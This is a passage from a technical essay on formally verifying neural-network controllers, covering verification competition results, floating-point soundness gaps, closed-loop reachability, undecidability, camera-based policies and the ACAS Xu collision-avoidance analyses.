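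However, we can infer little about networks in general from the 94% figure. Almost a third of the questions come from a single benchmark on sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and the winner settled all of those questions. Without that benchmark, the winner's share is 91%. Researchers also propose benchmarks with the existing tools in mind, and the participants vote on which ones go into the regular track. A few benchmarks are deliberately hard. One has 60 questions, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to settle in 1,000 seconds each. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

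A tool can also fail to prove a property because the property is false. In a benchmark of 45 robustness questions about traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any property, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, so in most cases the classifier lacked the robustness being tested.

### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

Some results look odd side by side:

| Benchmark | Weights | Input values that may vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
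|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every property in the VGG-16 benchmark. The two-ReLU policy shows how this can happen. If x stays between −2 and 2, z + 1 is never negative and z − 1 is never positive. One ReLU is therefore always on and the other always off, and bound propagation that keeps track of z gives the exact answer without splitting. If x can range from −4 to 4 in the same network, the bounds no longer determine whether either ReLU is on or off.

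A verifier's work therefore depends heavily on how many ReLUs can switch within the given set of inputs. Another benchmark in the competition rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs are undecided, which makes the same property harder to prove even though the network still computes exactly the same function. The work also depends on the property. In the two-ReLU policy, a limit of 1.5 needed no splits, while a limit of 1 needed one because it leaves no margin above the true maximum.

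Each question about VGG-16 is whether small changes to a particular photograph could alter its classification. In some, only one pixel can change, which presumably leaves most of the network's ReLUs fixed on or off, however many there are. The time limits are also longer, averaging 20 minutes per question compared with 100 seconds for the vision transformers.

For the transformers, every pixel value may shift by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The proposers deliberately made the questions hard by removing those that simple bound propagation could answer. Transformers also multiply activations together, so straight lines around each ReLU are not enough to bound them, and the proposers cut the networks down to two or three layers.

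One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this figure is doubtful. A tool loses points for a claimed proof only if another tool produces a counterexample, and the proposers had removed most of the questions with easily found counterexamples. ACT was penalised for ten answers elsewhere in the competition. The winner's figure of 123 is a safer guide to what verifiers can do on these questions.

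Proving things about transformers is possible in some settings. In one benchmark of image-generating networks, some of them transformers, only five input values vary, and the winner settled 20 of the 21 questions.

For control policies, choosing the input set is often a bigger obstacle than the computation. When a policy's inputs are a few distances, angles and speeds, an engineer can write down the machine's whole operating range, and a proof over that range covers everything the network could receive. For camera images, the coverage is much narrower. The 18 proofs about VGG-16 cover only images with pixel values close to those of the chosen photographs, not new photographs. An engineer also can't specify the set of all images with a child in the road, because no ranges of pixel values pick those images out.

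The taxiing controller in the table offers a partial way round this. Its developers put a network that generates camera images in front of the controller and treated the two as one network. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the look of the scene. A proof about this network covers every image the generator can produce from those inputs, but a real camera may well produce others.

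Premise 2 of the argument from opacity is thus already false for the network part of many small policies with a few sensors, at least for properties that engineers can state as ranges. For now, it seems to hold for the largest policies. The vision-language-action model π0.5 has about 40,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers in the competition, and no result from the competition comes close to a proof about such a network over a useful range of camera images.

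### From the mathematical network to the running program

Verifiers usually prove things about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The network on a robot computes with floating-point numbers, which are rounded after every step, to about seven decimal digits in the standard 32-bit format.

Even the two-ReLU policy can exceed its proved limit for this reason. One such case is the input x = −2 − 3 × 2⁻²², about −2.0000007, which a 32-bit number can represent exactly. If the program subtracts ReLU(z − 1) before it subtracts 1, the rounding errors cancel and the push is exactly 1. If it subtracts the 1 first, the push is about 1.00000012. In exact arithmetic the order makes no difference, and the proof that the push never exceeds 1 holds for both. An excess of a ten-millionth is too small to matter to a motor, but in a long calculation such errors can add up, and a controller that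 compares two nearly equal scores may choose a different action.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives another example. SoftSign, which some networks use instead of the ReLU, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but its 32-bit version sometimes does. More generally, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for the exact network but not for the program that runs on the machine.

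The verified network and the one in use can also differ for reasons other than rounding. Developers usually export a trained network to another file format before verifying it, and the machine may run yet another version. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that a proof may then apply to a different network from the one in use. It proposes defining the network once in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and using that definition both to run the network and to verify it.

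Verifiers also round their calculations. Katz and colleagues regularly measured the rounding error that had built up in Reluplex and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted an input as a counterexample even if it missed the conditions by a small tolerance. For example, the claim that the push never reaches 1.00005 is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = −4 would count as a counterexample because its push of 1 is within 0.0001 of 1.00005. One tool could then prove the claim while another offered x = −4 as a counterexample, and the organisers might have to accept both answers.

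In 2026 the organisers tightened the rule. The input must now lie exactly within the stated set, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is accepted and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof are no longer penalised. Ladner and colleagues concede that the organisers' run also involves rounding, so the verdict on a borderline case may depend on the software.

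Claims of proof remain harder to check. SobolBox, which came twelfth, searches for violations among sampled inputs and can report that a property holds when it finds none. Its developer says this is not sound, but SobolBox still received credit for proving 204 properties because no other tool refuted them. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from the usual search methods.

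Ladner and colleagues want every tool eventually to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. This check would catch mistakes in the verifier, but the proof would still need to describe the arithmetic that the machine actually performs.

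## Why is it harder to prove that the whole system stays safe?

A proof that the two-ReLU policy never pushes harder than 1 does not show whether the plant's state settles at zero or climbs for ever. A safety proof has to account for how each push changes the plant's state and how the new state affects the next push, for all starting states at once.

The usual method is reachability analysis. It computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get into from a given set of starting states. If this set contains no forbidden state, every run from those starting states is safe. Tools can rarely compute the set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a simpler and larger set that contains it. If the larger set avoids the forbidden states, the true one does too. If it overlaps with them, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach any of the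 states in the overlap.

### How a safe system can look unsafe

Take the plant x' = 1.2x + u again, with starts between −1 and 1. The policy is u = −0.5x, so each step multiplies the true range by 0.7. Suppose a tool uses a verifier to compute the exact range of the push u, −0.5 to 0.5, and adds this to the range of 1.2x. The upper bound is then 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.7. Reaching it would require a push of +0.5 at x = 1, where the policy gives −0.5. The next step starts from the range −1.7 to 1.7 and repeats the error on a larger scale.

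| Step | True limit on \|x\| | x and u combined as if independent | Same, with 4 pieces | Same, with 10 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 2.89 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 4.47 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 6.36 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

By the fourth step the bound has passed 5, the value at which runs begin to escape, and after that it can only grow. The tool therefore cannot rule out a crash, even though every run is heading towards zero and the verifier gave the exact range of the push at each step.

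The last two columns show one remedy. The tool cuts the range into equal pieces, bounds each piece separately and joins the results before the next step. Within a piece x varies less, so the mismatch between x and u is smaller. Three pieces are too few to stop the growth, but four are enough. With one state variable, this adds almost no computation. A drone has twelve state variables, and cutting each of their ranges into four gives 4¹², or about 17 million, boxes at every step.

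The other remedy is to keep the link between x and u. If the tool records the push as −0.5x instead of as a range, the next state is 1.2x − 0.5x = 0.7x, and the bound is exact. This is easy here because neither ReLU switches while x stays between −2 and 2. If x can start anywhere between −4 and 4, both can switch, and the tool has to enclose them between straight lines. The earlier calculation for that range, with z = −0.5x and a free slope α, gave

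u ≤ (0.75 − α)z + 0.5 + α.

Since 1.2x = −2.4z, the next state satisfies

x' ≤ −(1.65 + α)z + 0.5 + α,

which is largest at z = −2, where it equals 3.8 + 3α. With α = 0 the bound is 3.8, exactly the true maximum. Treating x and u as independent would give 5.8. The slope that was best for bounding the push alone, α = 0.75, gives 6.05, which is worse still. A tool that tightens its bounds on the network without looking at the plant may therefore be tightening the wrong thing.

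To keep the link over many steps, a tool has to analyse those steps together, with a separate copy of the policy for each. Over 50 steps, a policy with 300 ReLUs becomes a network with 15,000. Tools therefore often analyse one step at a time where the loose bounds are good enough, and several steps together where they need tighter ones.

Most plants also bend and turn the set of states. A car's position depends on its speed multiplied by the sine and cosine of its heading, so the tool has to enclose these curves between straight surfaces as well. The shape the tool uses to store the set can also add error. Suppose the plant only rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool stores the result as an upright box. Each box has to be √2 times as wide as the one before. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the true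 set.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) measures how such errors build up on a simulated rover with three state variables. It compares NNV, a tool that passes sets of states from one time step to the next, with the paper's own method, which computes a safety value at each point of a grid covering all the states. Both methods estimate the set of states from which the rover could hit an obstacle. NNV's set was 1.86 times as large as the grid method's over half a second and 3.17 times as large over two and a half seconds. The grid avoids much of the build-up, but it needs 100 points per variable, which is a million points for the rover and would be 10²⁴ for a system with twelve variables.

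### Working backwards, and how far ahead to look

Lin and colleagues worked backwards from the obstacle. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines this backward method with the forward one. When disturbances can affect the plant, it distinguishes the states that may lead to a given set from those that must. A tool has to include every state that may lead to a crash to prove that no run crashes, but it can count only the states that must lead to the goal to prove that every run reaches it.

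Going backwards through a network is awkward because many inputs can give the same output. For example, a push of −1 from the two-ReLU policy could have come from any x of 2 or more. But combining both directions helps limit how much the sets grow, because each covers fewer steps. A tool can carry the forward and backward sets to the same intermediate step and check that they don't overlap.

Either way, the answer depends on how far ahead the tool looks. Suppose the machine crashes when x passes 10. Every run that starts with x above 5 eventually crashes, but only those that start above about 5.81 crash within ten steps. A ten-step safety proof for starting values up to 5.8 would be correct, but the runs it covers that start above 5 would still crash later.

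A short proof can sometimes show that a system stays safe forever. Suppose one step takes every state between −1 and 1 to a state between −0.7 and 0.7. The new state is still within the original range, so the same reasoning applies to every later step, and the system never leaves that range. Certificates, which are functions of the state that prove safety or stability, build on related ideas. But a tool may not find such a proof, and a theorem rules out any method that always would.

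### No method can settle every case

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, study whether a plant controlled by a ReLU policy can ever reach a set of target states, such as crashes, from a given set of starting states, in any number of steps. They prove that this question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such system.

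Their proof turns computer programs into policies. A two-counter machine is a very simple computer with numbered lines of program and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it unless it is already zero, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The last line stops the machine. Here is an example:

- Line 0: add 1 to the first counter.
- Line 1: if the second counter is zero, go to line 0.
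- Line 2: stop.

This program never stops, because nothing changes the second counter. That is easy to see in this case, but no algorithm can decide for every two-counter machine whether it stops.

The state of such a machine consists of the current line p and the values of the two counters. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that takes in these three numbers and returns what they will be one instruction later. The network's output becomes the plant's new state, so the closed loop executes the program one instruction per step.

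ReLUs can do this because all the numbers are whole. For line number k, the expression

a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − k) − ReLU(k − p))

equals 1 if the machine is on line k and 0 if it is on any other line. To add 1 to a counter c on that line, the network computes c + a. To subtract 1, it computes ReLU(c − a), which stops at zero. For a jump to line m when c is zero, it computes the next line as

p + a + (m − k − 1) × ReLU(a − c).

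The last ReLU equals 1 only if the machine is on line k and c is zero, in which case the sum is m. If c is above zero, the sum is k + 1, the next line. The network contains one such piece for each line of the program, and at each step only the piece for the current line changes anything.

Suppose the target is "p is the number of the stop line". The run reaches the target if and only if the program stops. A tool that always answered the reachability question correctly could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. The construction needs only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state. One hidden layer is enough if the network can be wider and take seven steps per instruction.

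The theorem applies only to runs of unlimited length. For a fixed number of steps, with a ReLU policy and a linear plant, the copies of the policy join into one finite network, and a complete verifier will eventually reach an answer. The theorem is also about all systems together, so it doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones, such as the two-ReLU policy. Its construction depends on exact arithmetic with counters of any size, which a physical machine doesn't have.

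For many plants, a procedure can still confirm that the system is unsafe, but not that it is safe. Schilling and Zimmermann describe a class of such plants, including models of cruise control, for which the procedure checks one step, then two, then three, and so on. It eventually finds a run that reaches an unsafe state if one exists, and otherwise never finishes. Other closed-loop questions are also hard. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) note in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* that deciding whether a system settles at its resting point is NP-hard in general, even when the network has a single neuron.

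### What tools could prove in 2026

In practice, tools analyse runs of fixed length. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which treats plant and policy as one chain of calculations and applies branch and bound to the whole chain. It can split the policy's units and also the range of a state variable at any step of the run. Akinwande and colleagues compared it with five other tools on 12 problems with 2 to 12 state variables.

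CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12, CORA eight, immrax seven and the other three tools four each. In four of the problems the specification appears to be false, going by sampled runs, and "solved" there means only that the tool computed a reachable set. The other eight are the better test of proof, and CLIPPER certified six of them:

| System | State variables | Steps | Hidden units in policy | CLIPPER | CORA |
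|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart on a spring (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 300 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 192 | 3.5 s | no proof |
| Unicycle, a simple car model | 4 | 50 | 500 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Robot navigation, robustly trained policy | 4 | 30 | 128 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Robot navigation, standard policy | 4 | 30 | 128 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
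| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 512 | no proof | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 192 | no proof | no proof |

None of the six tools solved the last two benchmarks. Network size doesn't explain this. The quadrotor's policy has the same three layers of 64 units as the policy for attitude control, which CLIPPER certified in 3.5 seconds. The unicycle's policy has 500 ReLUs, but in a first pass only seven of them could be either on or off. CLIPPER never split a unit of a policy on these benchmarks, because splitting a state variable was always expected to help more. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that most of the looseness came from the plant.

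The docking problem has only four state variables and a linear plant, so its difficulty probably comes from the lack of margin. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. At the closest starting position the limit is about 0.403, and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396. An over-approximation that is 2% too large can therefore overlap with the forbidden states. The quadrotor has a wide set of starting states, in which six of its variables can each take any value between −0.4 and 0.4.

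The successful proofs often cover only a small range of starting states. The unicycle, for example, starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units across, with its heading and speed fixed to within 0.01. Covering an area of 10 by 10 units would take 40,000 such squares. At 79 seconds per square, CLIPPER would need more than a month to cover that area for that one narrow range of headings and speeds.

### Between the steps

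These results apply to plants modelled in discrete time steps. The original benchmarks describe continuous motion, and the researchers converted them with forward Euler integration, which assumes that speeds and accelerations stay constant during each step. A proof about the converted system doesn't cover what happens between steps, and the converted system can move differently from the original.

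The cart on a spring shows how much Euler steps can distort the motion. Suppose it starts at 0.65 and moves inwards at a speed of 0.65. Without control, the real cart would keep swinging between about −0.92 and 0.92. With Euler steps of one second, the step length listed for this benchmark, the uncontrolled cart's positions are 0.65, 0, −1.3 and −2.6. The specification requires the cart to stay between −2 and 2, and the controller can change the last position by at most 0.3, so the converted cart would break the specification at the third step whatever the policy did. Several tools certified this case, so they presumably used a shorter step than the one listed.

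A yearly competition covers the continuous versions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) applied to the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. These are not quite the same as the 12 problems in the CLIPPER comparison, which come from nine systems, some counted more than once. CLIPPER did not take part in the competition, and its results don't carry over to the continuous versions. To include CROWN-Reach in their discrete comparison, CLIPPER's researchers had to replace the part of the program that follows continuous motion.

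Comparing tools on the continuous results also requires care, because immrax analyses a slightly different system. In the benchmarks, the policy reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command until the next reading, whereas immrax models the policy as responding continuously. Sasaki and colleagues present the competition as a survey of what tools can do and decline to rank them. They still regard reasoning about networks within physical systems as a key challenge.

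### When the model of the plant is wrong

A proof about x' = 1.2x + u shows that the system returns to zero from every start between −5 and 5. If the real machine's factor is 1.3, perhaps because of a heavier load, that range shrinks to between −3.33 and 3.33. A machine that starts at 4 then moves ever further from zero, even though the proof is correct.

Engineers can guard against this by adding a disturbance to the model and proving safety for every value it might take. For example, the disturbance might be any number between −0.1 and 0.1, chosen anew at each step. At x = 4.5, the strongest push and the worst disturbance leave the state at 1.2 × 4.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 4.5, so the limit falls from 5 to 4.5. Allowing larger disturbances covers more possible machines but leaves fewer starting states that the tool can certify. If the disturbance can be as large as 1, the tool can't certify any, because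 the disturbance can cancel the strongest push.

The benchmarks allow very little for such errors. *Closing the Loop* lists a disturbance only for the unicycle, and it changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001. The proofs for cruise control and robot navigation assume that the equations describe the physical system perfectly.

The right allowance has to come from measurements of the real machine, over the loads, temperatures and wear it will meet, because it can't be derived from the network's weights or the equations. A proof about a physical system therefore depends on tests of that system, and it no longer applies if the machine drifts outside the range the tests covered.

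### Policies that see through a camera

All the policies in the table read positions, angles and speeds directly. When a policy reads camera images instead, it is hard even to state a useful property of the network alone, because an engineer cannot write "a pedestrian is ahead" as a condition on pixels. A requirement for the closed loop is easier to state. The car must stop before its distance to the pedestrian reaches zero, and distance is a state variable. Proving this is hard because a tool needs the full set of images the camera could produce in each state, such as when the pedestrian is 12 metres away, and no formula gives that set.

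One approach replaces the camera with an image generator, as in the taxiing benchmark. The generator turns the state and a few extra numbers into an image, the policy turns the image into a command for the plant, and the plant's new state goes back to the generator. The tool then analyses a system that takes in a few numbers, as in the earlier benchmarks.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this approach to an aircraft that uses a camera on its wing to follow the centre line while taxiing. The controller takes in 128 pixel values, but the aircraft's state has only two variables. Replacing the camera with a generator allowed existing tools for small closed loops to analyse the system.

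In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) had to simplify the system to get this far. They reduced the original images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 numbers, to 8 by 16 pixels in grey before the controller received them. They also replaced their first image generator, which was too hard to analyse, with a smaller network that imitated it. The proof therefore applies only to a controller that uses very low-resolution images, and it relies on an approximation of a generator that was itself an approximation of the camera.

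Cai and colleagues also studied a car that has to brake for a stopped obstacle. They divided its possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to prove, for each cell, either that the car always stops in time or that it sometimes doesn't. In the version that makes 20 decisions a second, they couldn't settle 3,868 cells. Analysing several steps together settled more cells, but beyond three steps the combined network became too large to analyse.

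CLIPPER closed 1,116 of the open cells. Most of these needed no analysis of the policy, because drag slows the car whatever the policy does, and from those cells the car would stop in time without braking. Later the same year, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all 10,000 cells by combining sampled runs with forward and backward analysis. They also settled over 80% of the cells in a colour version, which nobody had verified before. The settled cells include some from which the car hits the obstacle.

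The same study also improves the generator that stands in for the camera. Each of its extra numbers is a physical quantity, such as the lighting, so an engineer can say which conditions a proof covers. In earlier generators the extra numbers had no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of them did not correspond to any known range of conditions. The proof lets the physical quantities change freely at every step, although they stayed fixed in the training runs. Like combining x and u as if they were independent, this is sound but includes runs that will never happen.

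The generator was trained on simulated images and evaluated in the study by how closely it reproduces other simulated images. Even if the match is close on average, the policy could still fail on a real image that the generator never produces, such as one with glare or a dirty lens. Akinwande and colleagues accept that the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the generator reproduces real images faithfully.

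Lin and colleagues avoid generating images. In their version of the taxiing problem, a network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from the camera image, and a short formula turns the estimates into a steering command. They measured the network's errors on a set of simulated runway pictures. They then proved that an aircraft starting on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds, however the errors vary within limits that cover 99.68% of those measured.

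The error exceeds the limits on roughly one picture in 300, which at ten pictures a second would be about one every half minute. A single large error need not push the aircraft off the runway, because the proof allows for the worst errors within the limits at every moment. But the proof no longer applies once an error exceeds the limits, and the figure of 99.68% of pictures within them comes from simulator tests.

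Both approaches rely on a short list of variables that describes the scene. For taxiing, the list has two variables for the aircraft, and for the braking car it has the car's distance and speed. For a street, the list would have to include every pedestrian, cyclist and parked van that could matter, and how each might move. No one has such a list, so premise 2 of the argument from opacity would hold for a policy that drives through a city even if verifiers could handle a network of any size.

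## What did the aircraft collision-avoidance networks show about proof and simulation?

Researchers have measured one learned policy's average performance in simulation, proved properties of its individual outputs, and analysed its behaviour in a closed loop. The policy is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

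### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a table. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft and computed a score for each of the five advisories at every point on a grid of possible situations. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The grid has 120 million points, so the table holds 600 million scores. It takes up over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics.

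Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce the scores. When they penalised all errors equally, the network got the scores roughly right but often ranked the advisories wrongly. It matched the table's turn advisories only 72% to 74% of the time. A heavier penalty on errors that could change the ranking raised this to between 90% and 94%. The network needed only 2.4 MB, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. They therefore split the job among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. In the version that Katz and colleagues analysed with Reluplex, each network has 300 ReLUs, and all 45 take up less than 3 MB in total.

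Julian and colleagues then simulated encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise, and counted near mid-air collisions, alerts and reversals (advisories that switch direction). They had changed the table's scores between the two rounds of tests, so each network should be compared with the table from its own round.

| System | Simulated encounters | Near mid-air collisions per million | Alerts | Reversals |
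|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 155 | 55.5% | 0.7% |
| Single network | 1.5 million | 127 | 53.1% | 0.7% |
| Updated table | 10 million | 147 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 10 million | 185 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| 45 networks, final version | 10 million | 145 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

Simulations showed that the first set of 45 networks had about 25% more near collisions than the table. This result led to two changes in the training, and the final set did about as well as the table. A network can do better than the table it copies, because its scores vary smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the score at the nearest point.

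But these rates are averages, so they can fall even if the networks cause collisions that the table would have avoided, as long as the networks prevent more collisions elsewhere. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that millions of simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and suggested using Reluplex to get closer to such a guarantee.

### What the proofs about single outputs covered

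Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each on between one and 45 of the networks, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. Thirty-five of the counterexamples were to one property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues judged these acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The remaining counterexample was an input on which a network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

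For the 186 questions about these networks in the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues report 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

One of the proved properties shows how little such proofs establish about collisions. Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. But the aircraft are then closing at over 1,900 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second, and in that time even a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. The property is a reasonable check on the networks, but whether the aircraft collide depends on the advisories the networks gave much earlier.

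### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight. Each encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. It counts as a collision if, at one of the once-a-second checks, the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Nearly all these assumptions favour the system, so a collision under them is strong evidence that it is unsafe, whereas a proof of safety under them would be much weaker evidence that it is safe in real flight.

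The method starts from the collisions and works backwards. The two-ReLU policy, with its plant x' = 1.2x + u, is a simple example. Suppose the machine crashes at x = 10. If the last push was −1, the state one step earlier was (10 + 1)/1.2, or about 9.17. The policy does push −1 there, so 9.17 leads to the crash. If the last push was +1, the earlier state was 7.5. But the policy pushes −1 at 7.5, so no run steps from 7.5 to 10, and the search drops that route. The search reverses only the motion and then runs the network forwards to check each earlier state, so it never has to run the network backwards.

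With a whole region of states, the network might give different advisories in different parts of it. Bak and Tran avoided this problem with state quantization, which means rounding the state to a grid before the networks read it. All the states in one grid cell then produce the same input, so running the network once settles the whole cell, whatever the network's size or type. The search goes as follows:

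1. Divide the collision states into cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 of them, counting the five possible previous advisories and whether the aircraft are flying level or changing relative altitude.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier under the advisory then in force. This calculation is exact, because with fixed speeds and a fixed turn rate the motion is linear in the positions and velocity components.
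3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which a network would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left or the aircraft are far enough apart to be at the start of an encounter.

If no path leads back to a starting state, the rounded system is safe. If one does, the analyst runs the simulation from that state without rounding. If the aircraft collide, the original policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the analyst makes the grid finer and tries again.

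Bak and Tran proved that continued refinement either proves the rounded system safe or finds a real collision in the original one. In theory, a path could be traced back forever without reaching a starting state, but they saw no such case. This result does not conflict with Schilling and Zimmermann's undecidability theorem, because the original may be unsafe even if the rounded system is proved safe. The two systems can behave differently. If the two-ReLU policy received x rounded to the nearest whole number, it would not push when x was between −0.5 and 0.5, and the machine would hover around zero instead of settling there.

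### The collisions it found

On the coarse grid, the search usually took less than a minute to find a start from which the original, unrounded policy also led to a collision. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Relative altitude | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | level | 58 s |
| 114 | 1,100 | level | 61 s |
| 964 | 1,198 | changing | 75 s |
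| 111 | 390 | level | 159 s |

In the 58-second run, the policy advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came within range. The turn brought the aircraft almost into line with the intruder, which came up from behind and passed within about 310 feet. Bak and Tran suggest giving the system a longer range so that it can react earlier. But the direction of the turn also mattered, since a weak left turn begun at the same moment would have kept the aircraft more than 2,500 feet apart.

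The 61-second run is the most worrying, because the policy caused the collision, and a low average collision rate can hide such cases. In this run, the intruder was approaching from behind, and the slower aircraft was already moving away from its path. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the two would have stayed more than 4,000 feet apart if both had flown straight on. Instead, the policy advised right turns that took the slower aircraft through almost 90 degrees and back into the intruder's path, and the two came within 254 feet of each other.

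In the 159-second run, the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean straight behind, but they are very different inputs to a network. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause, and developers could look for the same fault in other policies.

The 75-second run is a marginal case, since the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart at the decisive check, just inside the 500-foot limit.

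### What random simulation missed

To compare their method with random testing, Bak and Tran also simulated encounters under the same favourable assumptions, drawing starting states evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in level flight and another 100 with changing relative altitude.

In level flight, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 runs, so a single batch would have been enough to show that the policy was unsafe. When altitude changed, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million runs. At least nine batches in ten must have contained no collisions, so a tester who ran only one batch would probably have reported none.

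The simulations also missed collisions at high speeds. In level flight, the aircraft's highest own speed in any simulated collision was 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882. With changing altitude, the figures were 343 and 964. From 300 million runs, a tester might have wrongly concluded that aircraft flying faster than 500 feet per second were safe from these failures.

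Neither set of simulations can check the other's collision rate. Julian and colleagues included sensor noise and chose encounters differently, so their 127 to 185 near collisions per million measure something else. The intruder's behaviour matters a great deal too. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, simulated level encounters in which the intruder turned steadily. Collisions rose from about 8 per million runs with a straight-flying intruder to between 411 and 599 per million, depending on the turn. (This takes their figures as percentages, which fits the rate that Bak and Tran found.)

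### The proof that succeeded

Since many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried restricting the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They used a finer grid, with steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. The number of cases was

16 positions × 4 own speeds × 24 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 altitude cases = 3,686,400.

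No path led back to a start in any of them, so the rounded system is safe at these speeds under the stated assumptions. The proof took about 32 minutes on a large server. It does not extend to slightly lower speeds, because the collision at 964 feet per second is just below the range.

This is a closed-loop proof for a policy made of 45 networks, but it is narrow. It applies only to the rounded system, and it covers speeds that few aircraft reach, since 1,000 feet per second (about 680 miles per hour) is faster than an airliner cruises. The analysis also checks the distance only once a second, so two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

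### How far the result carries

The networks were a research prototype, so their failures are not evidence about the ACAS Xu system that the aviation standards define. The collisions also don't show that compression was at fault, since the original table might have given the same advice in those encounters.

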